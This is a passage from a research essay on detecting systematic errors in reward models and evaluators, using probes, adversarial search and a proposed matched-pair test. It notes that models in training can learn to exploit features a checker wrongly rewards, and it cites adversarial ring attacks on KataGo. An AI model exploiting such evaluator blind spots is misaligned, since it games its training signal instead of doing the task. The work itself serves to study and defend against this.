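Leela's contradictions above 0.5 after a forced move were about this rare. A test of 3,000 positions instead of 400,000 would have had about a three in four chance of missing them all.

If a test on 3,000 states finds no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. In the earlier example, overrated answers at that rate made choosing the highest-rated of 1,000 answers worse than choosing at random.

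Training can make even a rare error important if the error is systematic. Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors that strike answers at random from errors that depend on some feature of the answer. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, they shrink the average training signal by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

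With error rates of ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, for example, the signal keeps 70% of its strength and still points in the right direction. But if the errors depend on a feature such as a keyword, a model in training can learn to produce that feature. A missed invariant causes systematic errors, so their frequency in a random sample is a poor guide to their frequency after training.

A tester who suspects that an evaluator misses a particular invariant can generate states where that invariant holds. If the evaluator misjudges half of those states, a random sample of ten will include at least one error 99.9% of the time, however rare such states are in ordinary use.

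An adversary can find errors that nobody suspected, as the ring attacks on KataGo showed. It also has to reach the position by legal play, whereas Lan and colleagues could place stones on the board but had no method for leading a program into the positions they found. An adversary's failure is only weak evidence of safety, because retrained attacks beat networks that had resisted earlier ones. Testing a reward model this way also requires a trusted judge, because there are no game rules to determine whether a high-scoring answer is bad.

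Guid and Bratko detected fortresses by checking whether scores stayed flat as search depth increased, but a reward model usually has no search. The number of steps in an answer can replace search depth, but a rising score is then less reassuring, as the impossible domino covering illustrates.

### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's internal activations. It could help distinguish a reward model that has no information about a dead end from one that has the information but doesn't use it in the score.

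*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used a probe to predict which solutions by a 3-billion-parameter language model were wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.953 on 200 new problems, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.674. Results for nine models ranged from 0.669 to 0.977 and did not rise steadily with model size. The paper's title calls the signal diagnostic, not causal, so a probe may detect errors from a signal that doesn't affect the model's answers.

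*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) probes reward models with six tasks, each covering a different aspect of what people prefer. A similar task could probe for whether an attempt can still succeed.

Such a result needs controls. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) compares a probe's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer:

recovery = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

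On the five-heap Nim board, where 90% of positions are won, a probe with 95% accuracy would have a recovery of only 0.5. The paper also uses a control task to check that the probe isn't producing the result by itself. It tests whether the network uses the information by changing the activations in the direction the probe found and comparing the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

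A probe that finds nothing is not conclusive either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf with 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, three decoding methods all failed to read the answer from the activations, yet adding a vector to those activations steered the output.

### A matched-pair test for reward models

Comparing states on either side of an invariant's boundary could also expose missed invariants in reward models. The following test is a proposal, not a published experiment. *Linking Process to Outcome* is the nearest precedent. It plotted scores after a fatal error in two selected solutions but did not pair those solutions with versions that lacked the error.

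The hypothesis is that apparent progress hides a fatal property. A reward model may penalize a hopeless attempt at first, then reduce the penalty as good-looking steps follow. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It found that evaluators tended to reward agents simply for retrying, even when the retry repeated the exact call that had failed.

Each test pair contains one attempt that can succeed and one that cannot, and the two differ in as few words as possible. For example, both can use the earlier loop that starts at 3 and repeatedly adds 7, but one must reach exactly 703 and the other exactly 700. Both attempts begin with the statement that they will reach the target, then correctly add 7 to get 10, 17, 24 and so on. The first succeeds after 100 additions, while the second never can. A program can generate and check thousands of such pairs.

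Domino coverings give another family of tests. One chessboard lacks the light corners a8 and h1, so dominoes cannot cover it. Another lacks a8 and h8, which have different colours, and can be covered with three dominoes in the top row and four in each of the other seven rows. Thirty of these 31 dominoes also fit on the first board, so attempts on both boards can start with the same 30 placements. One more domino then completes the second board, while the first has two dark squares left at opposite ends of the board.

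A third family of tests could use the earlier program that stores only a count and a total. The task would be to compute the mean in one version and the median in the other. Both versions can include the same input checks and error messages.

The task must forbid restarting or changing earlier steps, since a hopeless attempt could otherwise recover. The added steps must also be equally good in both versions. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) counts a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, but as correct if it follows coherently without strengthening the wrong conclusion. The additions and placements count as correct by that standard.

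The test applies only to scorers that judge the whole attempt so far, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does, or that estimate the attempt's chance of success, not to scorers that judge each step in isolation.

**The statistic.** Let Lₖ be the attempt that can succeed and Dₖ the one that cannot, each with k added steps. The score gap is

g(k) = r(Lₖ) − r(Dₖ)

For a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, σ(g) is the model's predicted probability that a judge prefers the attempt that can succeed. We would average g over all pairs at each of k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30. If the average falls from 1.2 to 0.3, the model has kept 25% of its original gap, and the probability at the average gap has fallen from 77% to 57%. An accurate scorer's gap should not shrink as k increases, because one attempt gets closer to success while the other still cannot succeed.

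We should convert step scores between 0 and 1 to log-odds before comparing the two attempts, because a lenient verifier might score both close to 1, which would compress the gap. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes this general tendency of a verifier to accept or reject steps. For judges that only accept or reject, we can multiply the share of good attempts they accept by the share of hopeless ones they reject. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses a similar product for steps because the product is zero for a judge that always gives the same verdict.

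**The controls.** Four comparisons would help to separate a missed invariant from other causes:

- Pairs in which both attempts can succeed, such as targets of 696 and 703, should have an average gap of about zero. Their spread shows how much the scores vary with wording alone.
- Pairs in which one attempt has an early but harmless flaw, such as a missing title that the request asked for, show how fast any early flaw fades. *Aligning Agents via Planning* found that evaluators got worse as agents' records grew longer, so some fading may have nothing to do with invariants.
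- Filler of the same length that only restates the rules shows whether length or apparent progress causes the change.
- Each number or square should appear equally often in hopeless and possible tasks, so that no single word gives the answer away.

The main result is the change in the gap for fatal pairs minus the change for pairs with a harmless flaw. If the first gap falls by 0.9 and the second by 0.2, the result is −0.7. Pairs from the same family resemble each other, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole families. This requires many more families than the three described here. Some families should stay unused until the final test, because a model may already know the domino puzzle.

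| Gap with no added steps | Gap after 30 steps | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About zero | About zero | The score never reflected the fatal property; a probe could test whether the network represents it |
| Clearly positive | Much smaller, while the gap for harmless flaws holds up | Supports the hypothesis |
| Clearly positive | Smaller, and the gap for harmless flaws shrinks as much | Early information fades in general |
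| Clearly positive | As large or larger | Counts against the hypothesis |

The threshold for the last row should be set before the test. One possible threshold is that the model keeps at least 90% of the gap on the unused families, with a lower confidence limit above 80%. If filler shrinks the gap as much as real steps do, that would also count against the hypothesis, because apparent progress would not be the cause.

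ProcessBench tests scorers on flawed solutions, but it doesn't measure whether the score stays low after an error. For scorers that output probabilities, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error. A scorer therefore gets full credit even if its score falls to 0.2 at the error and returns to 0.9 two steps later.
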